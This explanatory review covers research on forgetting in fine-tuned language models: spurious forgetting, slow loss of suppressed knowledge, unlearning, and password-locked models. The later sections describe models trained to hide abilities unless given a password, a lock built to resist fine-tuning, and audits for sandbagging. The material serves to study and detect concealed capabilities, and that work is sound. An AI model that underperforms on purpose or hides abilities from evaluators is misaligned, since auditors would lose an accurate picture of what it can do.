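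If the explanation is correct, spontaneous recovery may be uncommon in practice. People usually fine-tune models on data with patterns worth learning, and those patterns would keep the old facts hidden. Palit and colleagues expect the recovery to be weaker on real data than in their simple, deliberately extreme model, although they think the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained language model.

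### Comparison with the lower-layer account

Zucchet and colleagues had seen the same early collapse when they fine-tuned a transformer on facts about new people, but they concluded that training had corrupted the old memories. They found that the model's attention patterns stayed stable and that a small network without attention could reproduce the collapse. Palit and colleagues, who include Nicolas Zucchet, also place the change in the network's associative memories, and they add evidence that most of the early damage is reversible.

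*How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* found a comparable bias toward new answers in models that process images and text. A model trained to count objects began to put numbers into ordinary image captions, such as "There are 2 photos in the photo". As number words became more probable in captions, the model did worse on other tasks. It recovered some of the lost performance when it was trained on a different skill.

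Zheng and colleagues attribute spurious forgetting to a loss of task alignment, and Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift could be one way this happens. The two accounts differ on the input embedding, which Zheng and colleagues consider important. In the attention-only transformer, Palit and colleagues removed only 2% of the shift by restoring the input embedding to its state before fine-tuning, but 84% by restoring the attention weights that write into the hidden state. In the version with MLP blocks, those attention weights and the MLP weights each accounted for about half of the shift.

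These results do not rule out a special role for the lower layers, because the researchers grouped the weights by type, not by depth. Measuring the common shift while freezing different layers would show whether freezing helps by limiting that shift.

The new account may also explain why gradient projection failed for Zheng and colleagues. They blocked an average direction taken from other runs, whereas Palit and colleagues removed a direction calculated from the same run they were editing.

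A larger difficulty is that Zheng and colleagues drew the answers for old and new people from the same lists, as in set C. They saw a collapse, whereas Palit and colleagues found only gradual forgetting under that condition. Scale may be part of the reason, since Zheng and colleagues used 20,000 new people and Palit and colleagues used 500, and Palit and colleagues found that larger sets of new facts deepen the collapse. The model that Zheng and colleagues used had also learned to answer questions in a separate stage of training, which could have made that ability easier to disrupt. Until someone tests these differences, the common shift is a well-supported explanation of the collapse that Palit and colleagues produced, but only a possible explanation of the one that Zheng and colleagues called spurious forgetting.

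## When hidden knowledge is finally lost

In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, individual old facts slowly eroded even after most of them had come back. Hidden knowledge can therefore disappear if training continues. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yilin Luo, Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues measured how long this takes. Their model stopped using old rules early in fine-tuning, but its internal representations of those rules lasted for orders of magnitude more steps.

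### A grammar with half its rules deleted

Luo and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens, which are all the model sees. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so only one set of choices can produce each sequence.

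Suppose the symbol K can become CF or MA. The model learned both rules during a million steps of pretraining. For fine-tuning, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol at every level and trained the model only on sequences that followed the remaining rules. If they deleted the rule for MA, the model should stop writing MA, but it could still recognise MA as another way of writing K. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, so new knowledge could not have displaced the old.

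The researchers had the model generate sequences and counted how often the sequences used a deleted rule. Before fine-tuning, the sequences used one about half the time.

To measure what the model still represents, the researchers took a sequence written with the remaining rules, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the model's hidden states for the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the model represents CF and MA as the same symbol. If it no longer represents MA as a synonym, the similarity falls toward the value for two different symbols.

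They also trained a linear probe to read the symbol from the hidden state, using only sequences without deleted rules, and then tested it on symbols written with deleted rules. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both synonyms the same way.

To check whether the model could also use this information, the researchers gave it sequences full of deleted rules in which the last token followed from the remaining rules. To predict that token well, the model had to understand rules it no longer used itself.

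### What disappears first

The share of deleted rules in the model's output quickly fell to nearly zero. The hidden states for deleted and remaining synonyms stayed almost identical for long afterwards, and the model still predicted well from text that contained deleted rules. The representations and the predictions deteriorated at about the same time, much later in a run of up to ten million steps.

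The model stopped using the lowest-level rules first, because these connect neighbouring tokens and changing them gives the strongest training signal. If fine-tuning keeps k rules for each symbol, the time before the model stops using the deleted rules at level ℓ grows roughly as

k^(ℓ/2)

With three rules left, each level takes about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The researchers derived the formula for this ratio from the size of the first gradient step in a simplified model, but they say the argument is justified only for the lowest level. It is still unclear why the formula also fits the higher levels.

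By contrast, the representations of the different levels began to deteriorate at similar times. This fits better with gradual, general damage to the weights than with training removing the rules one level at a time.

Prompting did not bring the deleted rules back. When the researchers gave the model the first half of a sequence that contained deleted rules, it completed the second half almost entirely with the remaining rules. The two halves usually fitted together correctly, which showed that the model could still process the first half. A tester who looked only for deleted rules in the output would have missed this ability.

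### Steady pressure and accumulated noise

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by how weights move during training. Their optimizer, Adam, rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at every step. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the movements add up:

distance after t steps ≈ ηt

This is what happens while the model is learning not to use the deleted rules. Each batch also contains random variation, which pushes the weight one way in one step and the other way in the next. Most of these movements cancel out, as in a random walk, so the weight moves away from its starting point much more slowly:

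distance after t steps ≈ η√t

After 100 steps of size η, steady pressure has moved the weight by 100η, while noise has moved it by only about 10η. Moving a weight by a distance d takes d/η steps under steady pressure and (d/η)² steps under noise. The table gives an invented example with d = 0.01.

| Learning rate | Steps with steady pressure | Steps with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
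| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

A learning rate ten times lower delays suppression tenfold and real loss a hundredfold.

The noise affects all the rules, but training corrects any damage to the ones still in the data. The deleted rules never appear, so damage to them builds up.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, had found a similar separation of speeds by analyzing plain stochastic gradient descent mathematically. When many weight settings fit the data equally well, they form a valley. Steps away from the valley floor raise the error, and the gradient pushes the weights back within about 1/η steps, where η is the learning rate. The gradient doesn't oppose movement along the floor, but this movement is slower and takes about 1/η² steps to become noticeable. The analysis holds for very small learning rates and does not cover Adam. It also shows that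 movement along the valley need not be purely random, since noise can push the weights steadily toward flatter regions.

### Testing the noise explanation

If noise causes the slow loss, the two processes should depend differently on the learning rate. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. The curves for the model's output lined up when they multiplied the number of steps by the learning rate, but the curves for its representations lined up only when they multiplied by the square of the learning rate, as the explanation predicts. Late in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew roughly as the square root of the number of steps.

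Continued suppression of the deleted rules did not cause their representations to decay. The researchers tested this by removing a wrong token from the error calculation once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one, which made it about 3,000 times less probable. After that, training no longer pushed that token down. The share of deleted rules in the output levelled off at a small value, but their representations decayed just as before. This test does not distinguish random drift from the steadier, noise-driven movement that Li and colleagues describe.

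The researchers could also speed up or prevent the loss by changing where the weights moved. They added one of two small adjustments to every training step, where w is a weight, w₀ its pretrained value and λ the strength of the adjustment:

pull toward the pretrained weights: w ← w + ηλ(w₀ − w)

weight decay: w ← w − ηλw

Neither weight decay nor regularization toward the pretrained weights affected how quickly the deleted rules vanished from the output, because suppressing the rules took only a small change in the weights. But strong weight decay destroyed the rules' representations sooner, while strong enough regularization toward the pretrained weights preserved them for the whole run.

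Weight decay takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. If it acts faster than the noise, lowering the learning rate tenfold delays the loss of knowledge only about tenfold. The hundredfold delay therefore applies only where noise is the main cause.

### A bilingual model that stops writing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with real text. They pretrained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning, the model had stopped writing French.

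To test whether the model still understood French, researchers compared its hidden states for French sentences with its hidden states for the same sentences with the words scrambled. High similarity means the model no longer represents much of what word order conveys. The similarity rose sharply only after about 100 steps of fine-tuning. Until then, reading the beginning of a passage in French had helped the model predict the next English sentence as much as reading it in English. By the end of fine-tuning, the French text helped hardly more than it would help a model that had never learned French.

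The researchers then retrained copies of the model on bilingual text. The copy from step 100 regained its French almost at once. Copies from step 1,000 or later took much longer, nearly as long as a model pretrained only on English. That model is a good control because it lacked only French. The slow relearning, the scrambled sentences and the failure to use French context suggest that the later copies had really lost most of their French.

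The results were similar when the researchers dropped English instead of French, and when they used English and Turkish. But they ran each fine-tuning only once, and tested the noise explanation only on the grammar. Weight decay is unlikely to be the cause, because at their settings it would have needed about 170,000 steps to have a large effect, and the results were similar without it.

The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was also much narrower than in the grammar. Somewhere between steps 100 and 1,000, recovering French went from easy to almost as hard as learning it for the first time. A developer can't assume a suppressed ability will last through an ordinary fine-tuning run.

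Evidence from larger models is limited. The researchers fine-tuned two code-writing models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion weight versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, on Python files that used only one style of indentation or one way of inserting values into text. The separation appeared in only some cases. Because these are small choices of style, the results give little evidence about how long a model would retain a suppressed skill such as programming itself.

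### When slow relearning does not mean loss

An ability that takes as long to relearn as to learn for the first time is not necessarily gone, although the French results might suggest that it is. At the grammar's lowest level, relearning the deleted rules took longer than learning them from random weights, even when the probe showed that their representations were still intact.

The reason is that fine-tuning had made the deleted rules extremely improbable, and retraining first had to undo this. In the full grammar, each token has about six possible partners, each with a probability of about 1/6. A network with random weights initially gives each of the 24 tokens a probability of about 1/24, so training has to make a correct partner only four times as probable. If fine-tuning has reduced that partner's probability to 1/3,000, retraining must make it 500 times as probable, even though the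 model still encodes which symbol the pair stands for.

A fresh network learns these lowest-level rules in very few steps, so already knowing them saves little time. The higher levels take much longer to learn, and there prior knowledge saved more time than undoing the suppression took, until the representations decayed. Even at those levels, relearning slowed before the probe detected any damage. The relearning experiment used only one grammar and one pretrained network, so the exact times are uncertain, but one clear case is enough to show that slow relearning does not prove the knowledge is lost.

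Donoway and colleagues' measure, which adds up a model's errors as it learns, has the same problem. A suppressed ability produces large errors at first, so the measure could count undoing suppression as new learning. A probe trained without the suppressed material, or a test of whether the model still understands that material in context, would help separate the two.

### When there is no room for both

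Noise can destroy old knowledge even when a model has plenty of capacity to store it. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when that capacity runs out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated the capacity of one family of models at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights could hold about 2.7 megabytes.

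Marek and colleagues pretrained two such models on English. One saw 20 tokens per weight and the other saw 17,000, or about 100 billion in total. They then trained both on Spanish, penalizing any change in the models' predictions on text the models had generated beforehand. The first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

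This is better evidence of real loss than an ordinary fall in accuracy, because the penalty kept training the model to use what it had learned about English. If its English had only been hidden, the penalty should have restored it. A small model trained on both languages together from the start could not do well on both either. However, the researchers measured only the models' predictions and used model size and pretraining length as stand-ins for capacity, so they did not show directly what each model had stored.

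When a model has room, replay can prevent most forgetting, even if the model writes the old examples itself. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only a start-of-text marker, the model wrote passages resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes to its predictions for these passages almost eliminated the drop in its general knowledge and science scores. Zheng and colleagues had less success with model-written examples, but theirs had to match particular old questions.

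The number of new facts is a poor guide to how much a model will forget. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), teaching a model up to a million facts about random identifiers lowered its recall of old facts by no more than four percentage points. Facts with more meaningful subjects caused much more forgetting, because the model represented those subjects more like the ones it already knew. This result fits Palit and colleagues' finding that an old fact drifts toward the answers of similar new ones, although the experiment again measured recall rather than what the model had stored.

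### Learning rate and sharpness

The two formulas for weight movement suggest why a low learning rate might protect old knowledge even if training continues until the model has learned just as much. Suppose learning the new task takes c/η steps, where c depends on the task. Over that many steps, noise moves the weights by about

η√(c/η) = √(cη)

At a tenth of the learning rate, the run takes ten times as long, but noise moves the weights only about a third as far. The estimate is rough because real tasks don't push the weights steadily in one direction.

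Marek and colleagues found less forgetting at lower learning rates when they stopped every fine-tuning run at the same error on the new text. But below a certain rate, lowering it further slowed training without reducing forgetting. This would make sense if noise at those rates was too small to matter and the remaining forgetting came from changes needed to learn the new task.

Larger models show a similar benefit. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained a model with 7 billion weights to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored about one percentage point lower on the new task but retained about nine more points on a set of older abilities. They measured only performance, so the gentler training may have prevented suppression, real loss or both.

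Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, offer an explanation that does not depend on noise accumulating slowly. In models with about a billion weights, higher learning rates rotated the hidden states further from their original directions, even at the same training error, because doubling the size of a step roughly doubled the rotation but less than doubled the reduction in error. Most of this difference in rotation arose early in training.

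This does not contradict the late loss in the grammar, because a rotation can leave information intact. But it means hidden states can change a lot well before noise accumulates.

Rofin and colleagues also question whether models forget more after longer pretraining because they run out of room. They point instead to sharpness, or how strongly a model responds to small changes in its weights. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the rotation caused by fine-tuning stayed constant through most of pretraining and jumped when the developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate. Sharpness and forgetting rose at the same time. If the model had been running out of room, the rotation should have grown gradually as it trained on more text.

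The evidence for sharpness is correlational, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge. The two explanations may also apply to different models. The 6-million-weight models failed to learn both languages together, which supports the idea that they lacked room, while sharpness better fits the timing in models like SmolLM3.

### Damage that retraining does not repair

Experiments on unlearning show how quickly recoverable forgetting can become irreversible. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) responded to a series of removal requests by training Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, to make chosen texts less probable. They then briefly retrained it on the same texts. The table shows the model's accuracy on these texts, which was 78.9% at the start.

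| Learning rate | Requests | After unlearning (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3 | 70.5 |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0 | 2.1 |

After 100 requests, accuracy was very low at every learning rate. Retraining restored it completely at the two lower rates, but at the highest rate it stayed close to zero, even though the model was retrained on the texts it had forgotten. Before retraining began, the hidden states at the highest rate had already moved more than ten times as far as at the lower rates, so the size of this movement was an early sign of which models would recover.

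The training had ruined the model in general, so the failed recovery doesn't show that the model had lost only the chosen texts. Its accuracy on texts it was supposed to keep fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. More retraining might also have recovered something. Xu and colleagues rarely managed to make a model lastingly forget the chosen texts while keeping the rest of its knowledge. They came closest with a method that changed only selected weights, and only when the retraining did not include the forgotten texts.

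A more reliable way to remove an ability is to transfer the wanted abilities to a newly initialized network. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model that knew English and Korean to imitate an English-only model that had never learned Korean. Their outputs became almost identical, but the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized network trained to imitate the same English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as that model.

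Starting again from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the existing weights. After suppressing the unwanted ability, they shrank all the weights, added random noise, and repaired the wanted abilities by training the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. Shrinking and noise also destroyed the deleted rules in the grammar, but over a very large number of small steps. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but it also made the repair take more computation. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data, and required 60% to 80% as much computation.

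## Password-locked models and recovery from a few demonstrations

When retraining fails to bring an ability back, researchers often can't tell whether the ability is gone or the retraining was inadequate. Password-locked models remove much of this doubt. They are trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Researchers can measure how well a model performs with the password, then see how much of that performance they can recover without it.

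Suppose a locked model solves 5% of a set of problems without the password and 45% with it. After retraining, it solves 41% without the password. The retraining has then closed 90% of the gap:

recovered share = (after retraining − locked) / (with password − locked) = (41 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.9

Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed password-locked models in 2023 and built small ones that added one-digit numbers. The models learned to add six or fewer numbers correctly with or without the password. Given seven to ten numbers, they learned to add them all if the prompt contained the password and only the first six if it didn't. Roger predicted that fine-tuning on good answers would undo such a lock very quickly, but he tried only reinforcement learning.

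Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested the prediction on larger models and harder tasks. They hid the abilities deliberately because few natural cases are known. In one case they mention, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Krasheninnikov (2024) said in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk about the research, that with a locked model "we know what to aim for", whereas in a natural case nobody knows how good the answers could have been.

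### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses to a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it would exhibit it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know such a prompt, so it can be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer who set the password.

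Their example is translating single words from French into English. A prompt can reasonably ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't reasonably include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knew no French could look up the answers.

Many prompts fall between these two, and whether a prompt is reasonable also depends on the test. For example, if a prompt contains 20 French words with their translations and the test uses the same words, the model can copy the answers from the prompt. If the test uses other words, the examples mostly show what form the answers should take, and the model still has to know the words.

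A hint in a prompt can supply part of an ability. A model that knows no French could translate "liberté" as "liberty" if the prompt explained that French words ending in "-té" often have English equivalents ending in "-ty", but the same hint would not help it translate "chien". One way to check whether a prompt supplies part of an ability is to give it to a model that lacks the ability. Any improvement in that model must come from the prompt.

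The main password that Greenblatt and colleagues used was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It contains no mathematics or code, but a sentence like this might encourage any model to take more care, so they also trained the model to answer weakly after similar sentences, such as "Be careful when reading these questions." In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) explicitly required that the password for each of their own locked models give no information about how to solve the task, and that it raise the score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points.

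By this definition, a model possesses a capability only if a reasonable prompt can bring it out. If brief fine-tuning would restore an ability but no reasonable prompt would, the model does not possess it, even though the knowledge is stored in its weights. The definition is useful for asking what someone could do with a model through prompts alone. With this definition, it is also hard to prove that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might work.

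### Building the lock

For the coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues built the locked model in three steps:

1. They fine-tuned Deepseek 7B Coder, a model with 7 billion weights, on solutions written by GPT-4. This produced the strong model.
2. They fine-tuned a much smaller model, Pythia 1B, on the strong model's answers. This produced the weak model, which attempts the problems but usually fails.
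3. They took the original Deepseek model and trained it to imitate the strong model when the password was present and the weak model when it was absent.

If x is a problem, the training data for the last step are:

{(x, weak answer to x)} ∪ {(password + x + password, strong answer to x)}

Both halves contain the same kinds of problem, so only the password indicates which answers to imitate. But a model could learn the cruder rule of answering well whenever the prompt contains an extra sentence. To prevent this, the researchers put a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", in 80% of the prompts with weak answers.

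They built locked models for four tasks in this way, with some differences in how they obtained the strong answers.

| Task | Locked model | Model imitated without the password | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | 3,837 |
| Mathematics | Deepseek 7B Math | Pythia 1B | 12,500 |
| Criticising code | Deepseek 7B Coder | Pythia 1B | 3,726 |
| Multiple choice | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | 15,439 |

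For the critiques, GPT-4 introduced mistakes into working programs and explained them. The locked model had to explain what was wrong, and its answer counted as correct if it was close enough in meaning to GPT-4's explanation. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects, and the strong answers were the correct ones.

The researchers set aside 30% of the problems in each task for unlocking and 20% for the final test, so the model had not trained on either set during locking.

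Simple prompting did not unlock the models. On the mathematics task, showing the model up to ten solved examples did not help, and neither did two simple jailbreaks. Answers improved only when the prompt included the password or something very close to it, and a paraphrase of the password did not work. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to make the locks resistant to more elaborate prompts, so these checks show only that the locks were not extremely brittle.

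### How many demonstrations it takes

To unlock the models, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned them on good answers to prompts that lacked the password. On the three tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. On the multiple-choice questions, the model needed a few hundred.

When there were fewer than 256 demonstrations, the researchers repeated the set until the model had trained on 256, 512 or 1,024 examples, counting repeats. A model given one demonstration therefore trained on the same answer hundreds of times, over more than one gradient step. The researchers chose among the three training lengths by test performance, which probably makes the results look slightly better than if they had fixed the length in advance.

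The repetition doesn't weaken the main conclusion, because training on one solution a thousand times does not teach a model how to solve other problems. The weak models provide a rough check, since they remained weak even after the researchers trained them on strong answers to a tenth of the problems in each task (about 1,250 for mathematics). They were much smaller than the locked models, so they are not an exact control, but their failure shows that a few good answers help little when the underlying ability is missing.

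Fine-tuning brought the models close to their password scores on code and mathematics. On critiques, the models improved quickly but stayed well below that level, however many of GPT-4's explanations they trained on. When the researchers instead trained the locked model on the strong model's own critiques, it came very close. Further training had made the strong model's critiques better than the ones it first learned from, so GPT-4's explanations were probably poor demonstrations of the hidden ability. A tester who had only those explanations and no password would have underestimated the model without knowing it.

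Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more demonstrations because each answer contains less information and is easier to memorise. The correct choice among four options gives at most two bits of information, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens, many of which differ from what the weak model would have written. With only a few questions, the model can also memorise the correct letters without changing how it answers other questions. A model that guesses at random already picks the correct letter a quarter of the time, so some of the demonstrations don't conflict with the weak behaviour.

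The experiments do not separate these reasons, but a later result fits them. Taylor and colleagues trained a locked version of Llama 3.3 70B, called Cedar, to imitate a model with 8 billion weights unless it received the password. One demonstration restored its full performance, even on multiple-choice science questions. In that test, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer, so the demonstration contained a full argument as well as the letter of the answer. Cedar was also ten times the size of the earlier models, which may have helped.

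In the same experiments, training raised one locked model's score more than the password did. After training on one demonstration of a computer-hacking task, another locked model, Oak, improved by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised its score by only 13. Either the password had not brought out everything the model could do, or the demonstration taught it something new. New learning plausibly explains part of the gain, since two models with no lock each gained 10 points on one of the tests after the same kind of training. The recovered share can therefore exceed 1, and even a share below 1 may include some new learning.

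### Learning from weak answers

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which was better than the weak models but worse than the locked models with the password. The locked models then did better than Llama 7B, but often remained far below their own scores with the password, even after hundreds of demonstrations.

The stronger models probably surpassed Llama 7B because another model's mistakes are hard to copy. A mistake may depend on gaps in knowledge that the stronger model doesn't share, so the stronger model learns the general approach without reproducing every error. But it still learns some of the errors, which would explain why more demonstrations did not close the gap. This matters for real tests because a low score after such training could reflect the limits of the model that supplied the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues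 point out that Anthropic had tested its Claude 3 model for dangerous skills by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

As a check, the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak model that the locked models already imitated. Performance rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though these answers should have taught the models nothing. A small number of weak answers helped more than a large number.

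Since the content of the answers can't explain the gain, the training itself must have disturbed the lock. Repeating a few answers many times may move the weights away from the balance established by locking, while a large, varied set keeps reinforcing the weak behaviour. Yoon and colleagues saw a similar effect when retraining on meaningless filler text seemed to bring back unlearned knowledge.

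The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, and it was strongest when the researchers trained for four times as long as they did with the good ones. A large effect would have undermined the main result, because the good demonstrations might have worked merely by disturbing the lock. For multiple choice, the researchers reduced the effect by changing how they built the lock, training the model on only the correct answers instead of another model's probabilities for each option. They found no reliable remedy for the other tasks.

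### Unlocking one subject by training on another

A tester may have good demonstrations for only some of the tasks that matter. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others. They divided the mathematics problems by difficulty, and also into algebra, geometry, and a combined group for number theory and counting. They divided the multiple-choice questions into biology and medicine, law and business, science and technology, and everything else. They also used another model that was locked on both mathematics and code.

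Training on one kind of mathematics was as effective at unlocking the others as training on all of them. Mathematics demonstrations also improved the model's code, and vice versa. On multiple-choice questions, transfer varied by subject. Transfer was strong even with only four demonstrations for mathematics and code, and in tests that excluded the subject the model had just trained on.

The researchers then tried to make the locks independent by giving each subject its own password. A model learned to answer a biology question well only with the biology password, and weakly with the law password. Training on one subject still unlocked the others about as well as before. However, these locks were of lower quality, as the models did better without a password and worse with the right one, especially when the subjects were hard to tell apart. This left less hidden performance to recover.

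Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that "correct answers" in general are a more prominent pattern for the model than "correct answers in biology". If so, a gradient step that makes a good biology answer more probable does so partly by strengthening a general tendency to answer well. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report an experiment that supports this idea in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They compared a locked model's hidden states on school science questions with and without the password, and found a direction that separated the two. Adjusting the hidden states along that direction also unlocked the model's knowledge of hazardous biology, so the lock seems to have relied on much the same signal for both subjects.

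Fine-tuning on a subject that the researchers had never locked did not provide a way around the lock. They built models whose locking data left out one subject, such as algebra, and then fine-tuned them on demonstrations from it. The lock had spread to the missing subject, so the models were weak there too without the password, and unlocking them there took about as many demonstrations as usual. The paper's main text describes this approach as not very effective, which could suggest that the models stayed locked, but the detailed results show that they did unlock.

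Oak is a clearer example of transfer failing. Taylor and colleagues trained it to do badly only on hacking tasks that required tools, and only when the tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation, with two-space indentation as the password. Fine-tuning a model on tasks it already performed fully on did not remove this kind of selective lock. By contrast, Cedar was weak on many tasks, and a demonstration of one usually improved the others.

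A likely explanation is that a demonstration has to conflict with the locked behaviour to have an effect. If the model already answers a question well, training on another good answer produces only a small error, and that error is unrelated to the condition that makes the model do badly elsewhere. Broad transfer in one locked model therefore does not guarantee transfer in another.

### Locking a model from the start

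A serious objection to these experiments is that the researchers created the locks by fine-tuning models that already had the ability, and fine-tuning often makes shallow changes. Jain and colleagues had restored a suppressed ability by removing a handful of neurons. If a lock is only a shallow change to an otherwise intact model, a few demonstrations should be expected to remove it, and the result might not apply to an ability hidden in some other way.

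Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, with 18 million weights, that were locked from the beginning. The models had to apply simple functions to a list of four digits. A typical problem named two functions, "fn3 fn5", and gave the digits 1 6 1 8. The model had to write the result of the first function, 0 9 0 7, and then apply the second to get 0 0 7 9.

The model learned to apply all 32 functions correctly when given the password, but to copy the input unchanged for 16 of them without it.

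The researchers trained some models from random weights on both kinds of answer from the first step. Others first learned all 32 functions normally and then acquired the lock through fine-tuning. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to recover to the same level. Among the fine-tuned models, those trained on more locking data were harder to unlock. The objection is therefore partly right, because how a lock is created affects how easily it can be removed.

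But a small number of demonstrations still unlocked the models that had been locked from the start. Hinton and Plaut explained rapid relearning as a return toward the weights a network had before the interference. That can't explain this recovery, because a model locked from its first training step has no earlier unlocked state to return to. The demonstrations must instead have made the model use, without the password, abilities it had learned to use with the password.

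The experiment would be more convincing with a control model that had learned only the weak versions of the 16 functions, because the functions are simple enough that a few hundred demonstrations might teach some of them from scratch. The model also has only 18 million weights and works on lists of digits, so it is very different from a language model that acquires a hidden ability during pretraining. The result shows that a lock can be easy to remove even when fine-tuning didn't create it, but it can't show how much harder a more natural lock would be to remove.

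In a variation slightly closer to ordinary failures, the researchers replaced the password with a difference in language and format. They trained a model to solve mathematics well in English with formulas typeset in LaTeX, and badly in Spanish with plain-text formulas. A few good Spanish solutions were enough to unlock its mathematics in Spanish, although the locking data had contained none. The model could evidently transfer an ability to a setting where it hadn't practised it.

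Later work suggests that fine-tuning removes ordinary password locks about equally well from small and large models, but that some locks are much harder to remove. Le and colleagues fine-tuned eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap on science questions. They then trained one locked model further to push its hidden states away from their normal values whenever the password was missing. Fine-tuning this model recovered at most 19% of the gap. The model still had the ability, since with the password it scored within four percentage points of the original model. A researcher without the password could easily have concluded that the model had never had the ability.

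### How a lock differs from spurious forgetting

A password-locked model and a model with spurious forgetting both score badly on a task even though they still store the knowledge for it. In both, training on a small part of the task can improve performance on the rest. The same change can also block the ability across many questions. Palit and colleagues restored old facts by subtracting one common shift, and researchers have unlocked models by correcting the hidden state in a single direction.

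Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, describe how such a lock works from layer to layer. Early layers detect that the password is missing and move the hidden state along one direction. A later layer responds to that movement when the model settles on an answer. If v is the direction, h the hidden state and t the position along v that is typical when the model answers well, the correction is:

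new h = h + (t − h·v) v

This correction changes the hidden state only along v and contains no information about the answer to any particular question. Applying it at one layer was enough to recover the ability in 28 of 33 runs. According to the explanation, the correction has to come after the early layers have finished moving the hidden state and before the later layer has determined the answer.

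The common shift, however, is a side effect of learning new facts and does not depend on a password. A locked model, by contrast, has learned to shift its hidden states for some prompts and not for others. The effect of this shift on accuracy can also be more abrupt. When Le and colleagues gradually moved one small model's hidden states from the locked position to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way there and then rose steeply.

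The two kinds of model also differ in whether training maintains the hidden ability. Half of the locking data consists of good answers with the password, so the model keeps training on the ability while it learns to hide it, which is in effect replay. A locked model can therefore train for far longer than a sequentially fine-tuned one without losing the ability. Sequential fine-tuning includes no such replay, so the old knowledge can erode, as the French did in the bilingual model of Luo and colleagues.

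This makes unlocking a poor guide to how many examples it would take to recover a forgotten ability. The recovery test by Zheng and colleagues, for instance, used half of the old data. Recovering facts also differs from recovering skills. A demonstration in mathematics can prompt a model to use a method that works on thousands of other problems, but a question about one person's birthday can at most restore the model's general way of looking up birthdays.

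Every successfully locked model has a prompt that brings out its full ability, but this may not be true of every model with spurious forgetting. For example, Luo and colleagues' grammar model still represented its deleted rules but avoided using them even when the prompt contained them. Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a model does not possess a capability if no reasonable prompt can elicit it, even if retraining would quickly restore it.

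A password could nevertheless help researchers study forgetting. They could lock a model, continue training it only on weak answers without the password, and periodically test it with the password. The score on each test would show how much of the ability had survived at that point, and fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few demonstrations would show how much could still be recovered.

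## Recovering hidden capabilities without good demonstrations

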